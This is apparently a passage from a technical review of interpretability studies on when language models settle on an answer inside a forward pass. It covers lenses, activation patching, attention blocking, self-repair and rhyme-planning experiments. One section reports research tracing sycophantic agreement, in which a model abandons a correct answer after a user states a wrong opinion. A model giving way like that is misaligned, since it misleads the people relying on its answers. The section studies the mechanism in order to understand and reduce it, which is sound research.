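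Rana's factual questions may include some real late harmful reversals. In the three larger models, 52–60% of wrong answers were near misses, where the model picked the right option when Rana offered it in multiple choice. At the layer of the jump, the median rank of the right answer's centroid in the near misses was 1 or 2, depending on the model. Where the median was 1, the vector lay closest to the right answer in at least half of the near misses, yet the model gave a different answer. A late harmful reversal would look like this, but some of these cases will be misreadings, because the nearest centroid at that layer is an imperfect guide to what the model will say.

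### Whether reversals help

People who change their minds in perceptual tasks usually improve their answers. In the brightness experiment by Turner, Feuerriegel and colleagues, participants corrected errors about 3.4 times as often as they changed correct answers to wrong ones.

On the multiple-choice dataset QASC, Llama changed its leading letter on 35 to 37 questions after layer 18, and accuracy rose by 15 points. If 0.59 is the accuracy at that layer, corrections outnumbered new errors by 15. That allows at most 26 corrections and 11 new errors, so there were more than two corrections for every new error, and possibly many more. Across all four models and four datasets, accuracy rose after the hard decision layer in 14 of 16 cases. The clearest exception was Llama on SuperGPQA, where accuracy fell from 0.41 to 0.32, though with 100 questions this could be chance.

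So later changes do help on average, but this is less informative for models than for people. Someone who starts moving a hand towards a target is already trying to answer correctly. Ordinary training rewards a model only for its final output, so the leading token at layer 10 need not be a good answer. If accuracy rises from near chance halfway through a pass to well above chance at the end, corrections must outnumber new errors. The fairer test is to track the leading answer from a layer where it is already much better than chance, such as layer 18 in Llama.

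The correct token loses its lead often enough to matter. *Darkness Visible* reports that in a 12-layer model, the correct token led at some layer for 47% of tokens but at the final layer for only 39%, so about one in six correct tokens that took the lead had lost it by the end. Some of these were probably lucky early guesses, such as "the" leading before the model had used the context. The figures don't show how often the correct token lost to a serious rival.

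### What lenses and averages can hide

The choice of lens can shift these estimates by many layers. Zahedi and colleagues could read the intermediate step in a two-step question, such as "Texas" in the question about Dallas, from layer 7 of a 34-layer model with the Jacobian lens, but only from layer 22 with the logit lens. A reversal between those layers could show up with one lens and not the other.

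Hu and colleagues checked their work with the tuned lens on the models that had one, and describe the results as similar. But the comparison they present covers only how well the measures predict human behaviour, not whether the wrong answer temporarily leads under both lenses.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) gives a more extreme example. The researchers steered a Llama model with a vector that carries a task, such as naming a country's capital. The model then gave the right capital 88% of the time, but the logit lens and the tuned lens each ranked the answer in their top ten tokens in under 6% of cases. Steering worked best at layers 2 to 8, and the answer became readable only at layers 28 to 32. The lenses may have missed an answer that was already there, or the vector may carry only the instruction to name a capital, with later layers retrieving the answer. Either way, a vector can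 determine the final answer many layers before any reading of the leading token shows it.

Another problem is that the average margin can change sign even if the margin on every question keeps the same sign. Suppose the correct answer to one question leads throughout, by 1 early in the pass and by 6 at the end. On a second question it trails throughout, by 3 early on and by 2 at the end. The average margin goes from −1 to +2, which looks like a reversal. The average change-of-mind score is also positive, at 0.5, because the second question scores 1 and the first scores 0. The curve for OLMo-2-13B is an average over 42 capitals, and neither it nor the average score shows how many of the 42 the model reversed. A count of the questions on which the leading answer switched, in each direction, would be more useful.

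*Wrong Before Right* (2026) sorts questions by how far the right answer dips in the middle layers. Reducing the contribution of the late layers barely affected average accuracy, but it changed many more answers where the dips were deepest. On questions about negation, accuracy in a model with 7 billion parameters fell from 0.98 to 0.95, while 11% of answers flipped in the third of questions with the deepest dips and none in the third with the shallowest. On questions about who did what to whom, 29.3% and 3.4% flipped. When the models wrote their answers freely instead of choosing between two matched options, the difference was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant.

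## When the prompt stops influencing the answer

A stable lead doesn't show whether the model is still using the prompt. Researchers have to interfere with the prompt partway through the pass to find out. The evidence cut-off is the layer from which doing so no longer changes the answer. Luo and colleagues ran a similar check in rats, testing whether clicks after a rat's inferred commitment still affected its choice.

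### Altering the evidence or blocking it

One method changes the vectors at a word in the prompt partway through the forward pass. In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) gave three 32-layer models questions such as "What is the capital of Italy?" At one layer, they replaced the vectors at "Italy" with those for "France" from another prompt, so that only France was available to later layers at that position. The models answered "Paris" when the swap came early and "Rome" when it came in roughly the last third of the layers.

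The other method leaves the evidence unchanged but stops the last position from reading it. Setting the attention score for "Italy" to minus infinity gives the word a weight of zero. Measuring a cut-off requires continuing the block through the last layer. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) instead applies the block to nine layers at a time, which helps locate where a model reads a word, but later layers can still read it.

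Neither method fully removes the evidence. By layer 15, the question mark after "Italy" may hold information about the country, and the last position can read it from there. So, as *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) warns, blocking the last position from attending to a question measures only what that direct attention adds. Swapping only the "Italy" position has the same weakness. Both methods give a cut-off for a position, but the model may still be using information from that position that was copied elsewhere.

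The cut-off also depends on the kind of interference. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz froze all the earlier positions, so that later layers kept using the vectors from layer k, and separately replaced those vectors with random ones of the same length. On the capitals, freezing did little harm from about halfway through the models, but random vectors did harm until about the last 30% of the layers. The gap makes sense because a frozen vector still contains the country, so freezing tests whether the earlier positions need more processing. Replacing the vectors with random ones tests whether the model still uses those positions at all.

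The layer at which the prompt stops influencing the answer also depends on the task. When the answer was a phrase from a paragraph, Mistral-7B matched its normal accuracy only if the freezing began after layer 30.

### A claim of irrevocable commitment

In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) draws a much stronger conclusion from swapping subjects. "Prolepsis" is Jacopin's term for an early commitment that later layers sustain and never correct. Jacopin tested Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, on 89 pairs of factual prompts that the model answers correctly. For each pair, Jacopin replaced vectors at the subject of one prompt with those from the other, and grouped the results into blocks of four layers.

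The prediction changed in 22.5% of tests in layers 0 to 3, 17.6% of tests in layers 8 to 11, and none of the 596 tests in layers 12 to 15. Jacopin concludes that the factual decision is "irrevocable by layer 12".

Zero out of 596 is a clear result, but oddly, the swap also failed more than three-quarters of the time in the earliest layers. Replacing the subject completely before the rest of the model has used it should change nearly every answer. The 596 tests per block come from only 89 pairs, so each test may have replaced only part of a subject. The test is still good evidence that the subject's position stops mattering, but it is a poor measure of how hard the answer is to change.

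The bigger problem is that the swap did not include the last position. By layer 12, attention may have already copied the relevant information there, where the swap could not change it, as happened with Zahedi and colleagues' question about Dallas.

Another result in Jacopin's paper counts against the claim. Jacopin used the difference between the vectors for France and Germany to redirect "Paris" to "Berlin", and reports that this worked at any layer, with a probability of 39.3%. (The paper describes adding France minus Germany, which should favour Paris, so the sign is presumably reversed.) This test seems to have used a different model, Gemma 2 2B, so it doesn't directly refute the claim about Llama, but it suggests that factual recall is not irrevocable in general.

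Jacopin considers a rival explanation, that residual streams generally preserve whatever already dominates them. Both explanations assume that the answer had become hard to change, which the subject swaps don't show. (The paper's rhyme experiments do intervene at the last position, but they concern a different kind of decision.)

### Testing the last position as well

In *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, Yan (2026) ran both halves of the test on a different task. Llama-3-8B had to add two numbers whose sum was between 200 and 999, a range in which it writes each number as a single token. Yan saved the vectors from one addition and put them into another, either at the last position or at all the other positions. The table shows how often the model then printed the first addition's sum.

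| Vectors replaced | Up to layer 16 | From layer 17 |
|---|---|---|
| All positions except the last | about 99% | about 0% |
| Last position only | 0% | 100% |

The second row of this experiment shows that the sum could still be replaced every time, at the position it had moved to. Someone who had run only the first row might have concluded that the sum could not be changed from layer 17 onward.

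Replacing the whole vector at the last position is bound to work by the final layer, so smaller edits there are more informative. To test how the model represents digits, Yan subtracted the direction for one digit and added the direction for another, for example to turn 423 into 453. These edits still changed the printed sum at layers 24 to 26, but directions learned with a different neighbouring digit mostly failed until Yan rotated them to fit.

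Blocking attention gives the same cut-off depth. Accuracy fell to about zero when Yan removed the output of every attention step from layer 17 on, but stayed at 99.9% or more when the removal began at layer 18. The attention step in layer 17 is therefore the last one the model needs for this task, and the 15 layers after it can finish the sum from what is already at the last position. Some passages in Yan's text place the boundary one layer earlier.

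This depth doesn't apply to arithmetic in every model. When Ben-Artzy and Schwartz skipped attention in Llemma-7B, a model trained for mathematics, its accuracy on single-digit sums fell to chance wherever the skipping began. Llemma was also much worse at arithmetic before any skipping, with about 80% accuracy on the easier problems.

The move to the last position also happens outside arithmetic. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports it in three models that read "the linguist will see the student" and then had to complete "the student will be seen by the". Patching worked at the subject in early layers and at the last token in late layers.

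### Images that lose their influence early

Part of the input can also lose most of its influence before the answer has settled. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *The Evidence Anchoring Boundary*, studied this in six models that take images as well as text. The image occupies its own positions in the input, so they could alter what the model had taken from it without changing the question.

Each question asked whether a claim about an image was true, such as that a bus is yellow. The researchers removed the visual contribution to the residual stream one layer at a time, scaling the edit to the same size at every layer. They then ran the remaining layers and used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the output probabilities had moved. They placed the boundary after the effect's peak, at the first layer from which the effect stayed mostly below a tenth of its peak value.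 They set the boundary using 48 questions and tested it on 72 others.

| Model | Layers | Boundary | Effect before the boundary, relative to after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32 | 12 | 14 times |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 40 | 13 | 14 times |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 60 | 33 | 26 times |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28 | 16 | 18 times |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64 | 40 | 18 times |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 36 | 18 | 25 times |

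Lens readings of "yes" against "no" could keep improving after the boundary as the answer developed, presumably from visual information that attention had already copied to the text positions. Even after the readings stabilised, edits to the question could still flip answers. In a test with 96 triplets of claims per model, these later edits corrected only two errors in one model and none in the other three.

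The prompt still has a tenth of its peak effect at the boundary, so the boundary isn't a strict cut-off for evidence. For small edits, the KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the scores. A tenth of the peak divergence therefore corresponds to about a third of the peak change in scores (√0.1 ≈ 0.32), which could be enough to flip a close answer.

The measured boundary may also be too early, because an edit of fixed size has less effect on a longer vector. If the vectors at the image positions tripled in length, that alone could cut the change in scores to about a third and the divergence to about a ninth. Some of the drop may therefore come from this growth rather than from the model no longer using the image. Zhou and colleagues claim the boundary only for this kind of edit, and they acknowledge that a smooth decline would also satisfy their rule.

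Attention maps alone don't show whether the prompt still influences the answer. In one example, two of the models still attended to the area around a bowl in late layers, although visual edits at that depth generally had little effect.

### Switching off attention

Subject swaps and image edits each test one part of the input. In *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026) instead switched off attention from a chosen layer onwards, which stops each position from taking in anything more from the rest of the prompt. They used Pythia-410M, a small model with 24 layers, numbered 0 to 23.

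A language model predicts the next token at every position in a prompt. Nishikawa and colleagues looked at the predictions after "recognition" and "symbolic" in the prompt "While neural networks excel at pattern recognition, symbolic methods". They switched off attention at every position except the last and measured how much the entropy of each prediction changed. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread across possible tokens.

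They conclude that the two predictions stabilise differently. They also define a critical depth, the first layer from which the effect stays within a chosen tolerance, but they don't set a tolerance or calculate the depth. Their entropy figures give these results for three possible tolerances:

| Largest change in entropy allowed | Critical depth after "recognition" | Critical depth after "symbolic" |
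|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 18 |
| 0.2 | 22 | 20 |

The prediction after "recognition" settles seven layers earlier than the one after "symbolic" with the loosest tolerance, but two layers later with the strictest. The two predictions do respond differently, but which settles first depends on the tolerance chosen. Entropy can also stay the same while the leading token changes.

A second experiment comes closer to measuring an evidence cut-off because it tracks the model's usual top token. The researchers used the prompt "It would be a good idea to use this technique when" and this time switched off attention at all positions. The usual top token fell to second when they did this from layer 16 onward, but stayed first when they started at layer 20 or 23. On this prompt, the cut-off for everything before "when" is probably between layers 17 and 20.

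They then left attention on and switched off the feed-forward steps. When they did this from layer 20 onward, the usual top token fell to second place. From that layer, the model could reach its usual answer without reading any more of the prompt, but it still needed further feed-forward computation. Removing that computation is crude and can push the vectors into unusual states, and the result comes from a single prompt in a small model. Still, it shows how a pass can go beyond its evidence cut-off before the winning token is decided.

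An early cut-off can also mean the prompt matters little. With attention turned off from layer 1 onward, the usual top token still ranked seventh in a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Much of that prediction must come from the word "when" and whatever the first layer adds to it.

### What the second half of the layers does

Csordás and colleagues found a similar division in larger models. In Llama 3.1 8B, they replaced the vector of one token at a time with an uninformative average. On an arithmetic prompt, replacing any token mattered until about the middle of the model and had minimal effect after that. The pattern was less clear on a two-step factual question, but replacements in the second half again had little effect.

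Csordás and colleagues also skipped layers in the 70-billion-parameter version, at the earlier positions only, and measured the effect on later positions. Skipping layers in the second half made almost no difference, except for a few at the very top. The second-half layers still matter for the prediction at their own position, and lens readings begin to converge on the final output at around the midpoint. They conclude that the second half mainly refines the probabilities for the next token, using information already in place.

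Refinement can include changing which answer leads, because the feed-forward steps can overturn a lead without reading anything more from the prompt.

Csordás and colleagues also tested whether harder problems use more layers. If a model solves a problem in steps, later layers have to build on the results of earlier ones, so problems with more steps should need more depth. The researchers measured how deep the influential layers were, using 20 examples for each level of difficulty in a set of maths problems and for each number of steps in a set of factual questions. The influential layers were no deeper for harder problems or for questions with more steps. This suggests that the evidence cut-off may come at much the same depth whether or not the model has extracted enough to answer well, although the researchers didn't measure the cut-off directly. If the cut-off were a bound, strong evidence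 would reach it sooner. The pattern may depend on training, since smaller models that the researchers trained from scratch on maths did use more layers for later steps.

### An opinion that arrives before the answer

Different parts of a prompt can reach the last position at different depths. Wang and colleagues found that a user's wrong opinion dominates the answer scores in Llama-3.1-8B from about layer 19, but did not establish when the model takes in the opinion. *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examines this in the instruction-tuned version of the same model, using multiple-choice science questions that the model answered correctly by itself but got wrong after the user stated a wrong opinion.

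They took the vector at the last position from the run without the opinion and patched it into the run with the opinion, one layer at a time. Let D be the score of the right letter minus the score of the letter the user favoured. The effect of the patch is

recovery(l) = [D(patched at l) − D(opinion)] / [D(no opinion) − D(opinion)]

A value of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it fully undid the effect of the opinion. For comparison, they patched the same vector into a run without an opinion in which two of the answer labels were swapped. The model also gives a different letter in that run, but the swap justifies the change.

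With the swapped labels, recovery stayed near zero until layer 17 and then jumped. The four letters also began to separate in the logit lens at about that layer. With the opinion, recovery began to rise earlier, at around layer 12. So between about layers 12 and 17, the last position already held information that pushed the model towards the wrong answer, although the logit lens showed no letter with a clear lead.

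The opinion starts to reach the last position at layer 12, but its evidence cut-off could be later. Finding that cut-off would require altering or blocking the opinion at its own position. The cut-off for the answer options can't be before layer 17, because attention heads from that layer on still bring in the information that selects one of them.

Chen and colleagues traced the early effect to a small set of attention heads. Removing the output of these heads eliminated most of the sycophantic agreement and had little effect on accuracy when the user gave no opinion. This supports the view that the opinion biases which answer the model retrieves rather than overturning one already retrieved. In the Mistral and Gemma models they tested, the effect was spread over more heads. All three models have 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the depths and heads may differ in larger models.

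Eight of the ten most influential early heads stayed the same when the user described the wrong answer without using any of its words. Only four did when the model had already given the right answer and the user just asked if it was sure. In that case, several of the other heads carried the model's original answer, and patching in their output from before the user expressed doubt moved the model back towards it. Chen and colleagues infer that these heads suppress the original answer, which by then is part of the prompt.

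## When interventions no longer change the answer

A large enough edit to the final vector always changes the answer, so an intervention cut-off holds only for a stated kind and size of intervention.

### How large a push has to be

At the last layer, simple geometry gives the smallest edit that works. Let h be the final vector and v the direction that separates the two answers' scores, as in the reversal condition. Springfield leads as long as v · h is positive. The shortest edit that removes this lead points straight against v, and its length is

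(v · h) / |v| = |h| cos θ

where |h| is the length of h and θ is the angle between h and v. If the cosine is 0.1, an edit a tenth as long as the vector itself brings the two cities level, and a slightly longer one puts Chicago ahead.

Suppose an experimenter makes the same edit at an earlier layer. If the later layers added exactly what they would have added anyway, the final lead would fall by the same amount at any depth. But later layers react to the edit, and the gain measures by how much:

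gain = change in the final lead / change in the lead at the edited layer

Both changes are measured before normalisation. The answer flips when the edit's initial effect, multiplied by the gain, is larger than the lead the original answer would have had at the end of the pass without the edit.

In the invented 40-layer model, the gain was 2.6 after layer 32 and fell to 1 at the last layer. The smaller push stopped working because too few layers remained to amplify it, not because later layers counteracted it. A stronger form of lock-in would need a gain below 1, meaning that later layers undo part of the push.

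### Disturbances that models absorb

A small disturbance early in a pass can have almost no effect on the output. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) ran pairs of prompts such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". They took the two prompts' vectors at the last position after the first layer, A and B, and replaced A with a mixture, A + t(B − A), for 50 values of t from 0 to 1. As t increased, the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again.

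Janiak and colleagues call the flat stretches stable regions. When the two prompts meant nearly the same thing, such as a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of "dust", the output changed gradually, presumably because both vectors lay in the same region. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump was steeper in larger models and steepened during training. In untrained models, the output changed almost in proportion to t, so models learn the regions. Gemma was an exception, and the researchers don't explain why.

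An experimenter who tried only t = 0.3 might conclude that the answer was fixed, when a slightly larger step would have changed it. The flat stretch is also weak evidence that the model had committed to an answer, because the researchers mixed the vectors after the first layer, before the model could have worked out much of one. The flat stretch seems to keep "very" distinct from "in". When the researchers mixed the vectors after layer 7 of a 28-layer model instead, the change was smoother, though a jump remained.

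*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) notes that this robustness is known to be stronger when more layers lie between the disturbance and the measurement. It therefore protects a model better against early disturbances than against late ones, whereas a late lock-in would produce the opposite pattern.

Their own experiments show that the direction of a disturbance matters too. They turned the vector after layer 2 by a growing angle, without changing its length, and recorded the angle at which the vector near the end of the pass had clearly moved. Some directions stood for a concept, such as gender or wealth, and others were random or mixed two concepts. Let x and y be the amounts of two concepts in a disturbance, each as a share of the amount that would be enough by itself. The boundary between too little and enough follows

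x^p + y^p = 1

Only the overall size of the disturbance matters if p is 2, but if p is larger, a mixture of concepts has to be bigger than a pure concept to have the same effect. Random directions gave a p of about 2, while concepts gave about 2.3 across six models. At a p of 2.3, an even mixture of two equally effective concepts has to be 2^(1/2 − 1/2.3), or about 1.05, times as large as either concept alone.

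A difference of 5% is too small to matter for most tests of whether an answer is fixed, but individual directions differ much more. By one measure of the effect on the output, the most effective had about 70 times the influence of the least effective. A test that pushes in a random direction could therefore put the intervention cut-off far too early. Neither study counted how often the model's answer changed, so their results describe the sensitivity of the whole computation, which includes more than the choice between two answers.

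### Disturbances that fade

A disturbance can also shrink as the pass goes on. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) added a vector for a concept to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's internal vectors for one sentence in a prompt, then compared the disturbed vectors with those from a normal pass. The difference along the added direction decayed exponentially over the following layers, and the disturbed vectors ended up pointing in nearly the same direction as the normal ones.

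The second measurement is weak evidence of active correction, because the residual stream grows in norm, so a disturbance of constant size changes its direction less and less even if no layer corrects anything. The decay along the added direction is better evidence, but it could also occur because later layers moved the information into other directions.

A disturbance can fade where the experimenter added it while its influence on the answer grows. Hahami and colleagues asked the model which of five sentences contained an added vector. When they added the vector at layer 2, every attention head in layer 3 increased its attention to that sentence more than to any other. Attention copied the information needed for the answer to the last position. Under the logit lens, the correct sentence's number ranked first in 28% of trials at layer 4, 60% by layer 12 and 72% by layer 20, compared with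 20% by chance.

In a version with ten sentences, the model found the right one up to 88% of the time when the vector was added at layer 2, but did no better than chance from layer 11 onwards. Hahami and colleagues attribute this to both fading and the lack of remaining layers. Fading is an unlikely cause, because a disturbance added later has fewer layers in which to fade. If a disturbance lost 10% of its size at each layer, one added at layer 2 would have about 5% left by the end of the pass, and one added at layer 20 would have about 31%.

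The lack of remaining layers is a more plausible cause, since the model still has to turn the disturbance into a sentence number. Two other causes could contribute. The added vectors had the same range of lengths at every layer, so they were weaker relative to the longer vectors in later layers. They were also added at the sentence positions, and the last position may have stopped taking in much information from those positions by then.

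Jacopin reports something closer to a gain below 1. In tests of factual recall, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B absorbed 92% and 81% of a push within one or two layers, unless it was longer than about 1.2 times the distance between the vectors for the two contrasting prompts. That is a strong tendency to return, since a push below this threshold could cover the whole distance from one prompt's state to the other's. Pushes above the threshold got through.

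### Self-repair

Researchers first noticed that models compensate for damage when removing components changed the output less than expected. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave a 7-billion-parameter model factual prompts and replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts. They compared how much the layer directly added to the score of the model's top token with how much that score fell after the replacement. For most prompts and layers, the score fell by less than the layer had directly added. It should have fallen by at least that much, because later layers may also depend on the missing output.

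In one example, McGrath and colleagues disabled the attention step in layer 18, and the attention step in layer 20 then added more to the top token's score than usual. Late feed-forward steps, which normally lowered that score, lowered it less. They call this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads, although the compensation is only partial on average. Their model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, so it had not been trained to work with parts missing.

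In 2024, Rushing and Nanda attributed some of this self-repair to the final normalisation and some to a small set of late neurons. If removing a component shortens the final vector, normalisation divides by a smaller number and enlarges every remaining contribution. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) call Rushing and Nanda's study the most systematic so far but dispute its conclusion.

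They argue that much of the apparent repair was already there before anyone removed a component. Suppose one component adds 4 to Springfield's lead, and a later component reads that signal and subtracts half of it, for a net gain of 2. If an experimenter removes the first component, the second has nothing to subtract, so the lead falls by 2 instead of 4. The second component still subtracts half of whatever it reads, so no backup has switched on, even though the model appears to have repaired half the damage.

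To test this, Ahmad and colleagues asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed in one detail and had the opposite verdict. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53–57% of the total preference for the correct verdict. The researchers varied the signal from these core neurons by a dose, λ. At λ = 1 the core neurons have their normal values, at λ = −1 they have the values from the partner statement, and at λ = 0 they are halfway between. For each later component, they measured how much it supported the correct verdict at different doses, and found that between −1 and 1 a straight line fits well:

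support = own + γλ

"Own" is the component's support when the core gives no signal either way. A negative γ makes the component a counterweight, which supports the verdict less when the core supports it more. Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably to the dose, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the responses at ½ and −½ with a typical error of 9% of each component's range. A backup that switched on only after the core had failed would have bent the response away from a straight line.

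The same reasoning shows why the method of removal matters. Let m be the midpoint of a core neuron's two values, and Δ its value on the partner statement minus its value on the statement being tested. Setting the neuron to a value v gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Suppose a neuron's value is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so m is 2. An experimenter sets it to zero, intending to remove its signal. On the true statement, the dose is 2 × 2 / (−2) = −2, which reverses the signal and doubles it. On the false statement, the dose is 2 × 2 / 2 = +2, which doubles the normal signal. Neither dose removes the signal, and the counterweights then respond to doses the experimenter never chose. This may account for part of what earlier studies recorded as self-repair.

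The evidence from Ahmad and colleagues doesn't yet support their broader claim that self-repair has a single explanation. They studied one task at one position, and selected components whose weights were linked to words for truth or falsehood, so the high share of counterweights may not hold elsewhere. In a different task in GPT-2 Small, only seven of the ten attention heads they could test followed the rule, though all seven were counterweights. They have a stronger case against normalisation as the explanation, since it accounted for at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked.

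### Why self-repair is not a change of mind

A lens reading in a damaged pass could show Chicago ahead just after the damage and Springfield ahead again a few layers later. This would count as a change of mind if any reversal of the leading answer does, even though the final answer is the one the model would have given without the damage. Nobody would say that a person reaching for the left-hand target had changed their mind if someone knocked their arm on the way and they still reached it.

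Self-repair therefore looks more like evidence of commitment, because it preserves an answer against interference. But if the counterweight explanation is right, the answer is harder to overturn by early damage and easier to overturn by a late push. In the example with 4 and −2, an experimenter who weakens the first component has to remove its entire signal of 4 to erase Springfield's lead, while one who waits until both components have run needs only a push worth 2. McGrath and colleagues' finding that late feed-forward steps tend to lower the leading token's score is consistent with this.

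### The rhyme experiments

Jacopin's claim that models commit irrevocably also rests on experiments with rhyme. Researchers at Anthropic had reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to pick a rhyme before it writes the line. They studied features, which are patterns that a separately trained network (a cross-layer transcoder) finds in the model's activity and that an experimenter can turn up or down. Features for possible rhyme words became active at the line break, and changing them altered the end of the next line in 70% of 25 poems.

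Jacopin used Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers numbered 0 to 25. In one prompt, the third line of a poem ends in "about" and the fourth stops before its last word. Jacopin turned down the features for words that rhyme with "about" and turned up the feature for "around", one position at a time. The probability of "around" stayed at roughly 5 in 100 million for interventions at every position except the last, where it reached 45.7%.

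Most attempts had far less effect. Of 136 combinations of prompt and injected word, only nine raised the word's probability to 10% or more, and 98 left it below one in a million. The effect was largest at the last position in 70% of the combinations.

In July 2026, Jacopin published corrections that change how the experiment should be interpreted. The first version called the last position the "planning site", Anthropic's term. According to the corrections, Anthropic's site is the line break, and the same intervention there does nothing in these smaller models. The last position is where the model computes the next word, so a spike there is no evidence that the model chose the rhyme in advance. Jacopin also downgraded a claim about how many layers commitment requires to a hypothesis, and withdrew some feature readings that no causal result depended on.

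### The direct test of irrevocability

Jacopin then tried to reverse the forced choice by injecting a feature for "back" in layers 23 to 25, at strengths of up to 20, while keeping the injection of "around" at strength 10 in layers 22 to 25. The last column of this table is the margin between the two words, calculated from their probabilities.

| Strength of "back" | Probability of "around" | Probability of "back" | Margin of "around" over "back" |
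|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.457 | 8.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 20.2 |
| 5 | 0.472 | 9.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 17.7 |
| 10 | 0.486 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 15.2 |
| 15 | 0.499 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 12.9 |
| 20 | 0.509 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 10.5 |

"Back" never came close to winning, and "around" gained a little at the expense of other words. But each additional 5 units of injection strength reduced the lead of "around" over "back" by between 2.3 and 2.5, with no sign of levelling off, and the strongest injection removed almost half of it. If the trend continued, the two words would be level at a strength of about 42, though such a strong injection might well break the model's output. This steady decline suggests that the commitment is not irrevocable, contrary to Jacopin's conclusion.

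The design has a more basic flaw. Jacopin injected "back" only in layers where the injection of "around" was still running, so the test set one intervention against another. It can't show whether the model would have kept "around" once that first injection stopped. A fairer test would inject "around" at layer 22 only, or use a rhyme the model had chosen without intervention, and then inject a competing word in later layers.

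Jacopin also points out that one attention head, in layer 21, didn't respond to the injection of "back" at any strength. The injection was at layers 23 to 25, which run after layer 21, so it couldn't have affected the head in the same pass. The injection at layer 22 also comes too late to have set up the head's behaviour, although Jacopin suggests it did.

In another result from the same paper, turning up a feature for "black" at layer 25, the final layer, raised the word's probability to 52.2% when the natural rhyme was turned down and there was no competing injection. Intervening this late is close to the trivial case of editing the output directly, but it means that this kind of intervention can work on that prompt up to the end of the pass.

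Jacopin also had Gemma complete ten couplets while skipping some of its layers. Two of the ten rhymed with all layers in place, none without layers 22 to 25, and eight without layers 24 and 25. Jacopin concludes from the zero that commitment needs layers 22 to 25, but zero out of ten is compatible with a true rate of up to 26%, which includes the normal rate of two in ten. The rise from two to eight is harder to explain by chance. It suggests that the last two layers often replace a rhyme the model would otherwise have written, which would contradict the claim that the model never revises. But writing a line takes many passes, so skipping layers could also have changed the words before the rhyme.

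### Removing the answer late in the pass

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, intervened on the answer itself. They took d, the direction of the answer token's row in the output matrix, scaled it to length 1 and subtracted it from the vector at the last position:

new h = h − α (h · d) d

With α = 1, this removes the part of the vector that directly favours the answer. With α = 10, it reverses that part and makes it nine times as large. The models then wrote a new response of up to 256 tokens, and Li and colleagues counted how often the answer changed from correct to incorrect or the reverse. They tried four values of α, from 1 to 10, and reported the one with the largest effect on the answer's probability.

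| Model and task | Cases | 50% of depth | 75% | 86% | 93–97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B, planning | 20 | 10% | 25% | 55% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B, maths | 20 | 40% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, planning | 60 | 38% | 25% | 27% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 60 | 7% | 7% | 23% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, science questions | 20 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 55% in the first row is the largest effect in the study, and it came 86% of the way through the pass. It represents 11 of 20 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to three-quarters. On maths problems, the same model was most sensitive halfway through. Hard science questions showed almost no effect in any of the four models tested, possibly because their answers don't lie along one direction.

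These results count against the idea that answers generally become fixed around the middle of the pass. They are weaker evidence that the model was still open to a different answer. In the setting that produced the 55% figure, strong ablation sometimes destroyed the text. One response began sensibly and then repeated a fragment of the answer, and another contained only such fragments. Both count as changes if the original answer was correct. This model normally gets over 98% of the planning problems right, so most of the changes must have been from right answers to wrong or garbled ones. But in at least one case, ablation turned a smaller model's wrong answer into the right one, which is hard to explain as damage alone.

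Replacing the whole vector also tends to work best late. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) studies questions for which a model has learned both an older and a newer answer. Replacing the vector rarely changed the answer in the first 60% of the layers, then worked increasingly often. In Llama-3.1-8B, it worked best at the very last layer. This is expected, because a late vector from a pass that ends in the newer answer already contains most of that answer. The rising success rate therefore shows where the answer is already present, but it can't show that the model is still undecided there in any meaningful sense.

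Patching can also raise the probability of both answers. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, it made the newer answer about 2.4 times as probable, averaged per token, and the older one 1.3 times as probable. In the three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the older answer became less probable, as one would expect if the patch moved the model from one answer to the other.

### A spike of uncertainty

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, studied one such switch in detail. They offered Qwen3-4B, a 36-layer model, a choice between $20,000 in six months and $500,000 in ten years. It chose the $500,000. When the prompt also asked for the option with the greatest benefit within eight months, it chose the $20,000.

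The researchers then patched vectors from the prompt with the deadline into the prompt without it, at the position where the model names its choice. Patching at layer 20 moved the choice only about 10% of the way towards the smaller sum. By layer 24, patching moved the choice all the way.

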